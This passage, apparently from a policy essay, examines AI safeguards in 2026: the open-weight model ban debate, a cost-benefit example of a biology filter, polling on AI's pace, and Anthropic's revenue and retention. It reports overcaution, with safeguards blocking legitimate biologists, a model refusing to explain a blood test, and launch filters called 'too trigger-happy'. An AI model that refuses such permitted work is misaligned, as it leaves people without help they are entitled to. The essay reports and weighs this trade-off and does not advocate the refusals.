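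Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden flaws that an attacker might exploit, but points out that a ban on them would have left Hugging Face without the tool it needed. He wants officials to test how well models help with real defensive work instead of sorting them by country.

In late July, Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, cited reports that some American officials were considering a ban on open-weight models. Nvidia organised an open letter supporting the models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that OpenAI and Google signed it late and that Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied to critics that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.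 Masnick was unconvinced and accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes the models good.

A ban would probably make the outcome in the filter example worse. Law-abiding biologists would stop using the open-weight model and again lose $10,000 each, while attackers could keep the copies they already had. If 70% of the misuse still moved to that model, the public would gain $15 million and the biologists would lose $20 million, turning the filter's net gain of $7 million into a net loss of $5 million.

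Mowshowitz quotes Ball as saying that the reaction to the concealed limits on AI research was "reinvigorating the anti-SB-1047 coalition", the alliance that had fought California's first AI safety bill. The safeguard affected 0.03% of one company's traffic, but it may have made unrelated safety laws harder to pass.

### The people who stayed

Most Americans nevertheless seem to want AI to develop more slowly. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), AP-NORC reported that 64% of American adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. Politicians who attack safeguards on behalf of the people those safeguards block may therefore find that few voters support them.

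But people give nothing up by telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast. Someone who says so might still be annoyed when a model refuses to explain her blood test, or might change her mind if she fell ill and a slower pace meant waiting longer for a cure. A better survey would describe a particular safeguard and ask people what they would give up to have it. Olson would also expect most of the 64% to do little about their opinion, though California and New York both passed safety laws despite well-funded opposition.

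Anthropic's customers have not left in large numbers either. Minevich cites an analysis that put the company at about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. Many people were therefore still willing to pay its higher prices. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, noted in October that the company's revenue was still growing fast, though more slowly than before. Fortune reported in November that revenue had reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

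These totals give almost no information about biologists. If 2,000 of them each spent $5,000 a year on Claude and all left, Anthropic would lose $2.5 million a quarter, or about one dollar in 7,000. Because a small group can't put much pressure on a company that size by leaving, its complaints matter more than the revenue it takes away.

Many of those who stayed had a good reason. Mowshowitz, like Anthropic, compares releasing Fable 5 with not releasing it. On that comparison, Fable 5 would not have been released without the safeguards, and users would have had Opus 4.8 for every question instead of about one in 20.

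Anthropic has mostly responded to complaints by keeping its safeguards but narrowing them or explaining them better. Fable still blocks virology, for example, and only verified users get the looser cybersecurity safeguards. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined the company, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" and hoped Anthropic would tune them.

Pressure can also make a safeguard broader, as it did when Anthropic added a stricter cybersecurity classifier to get the June order lifted.
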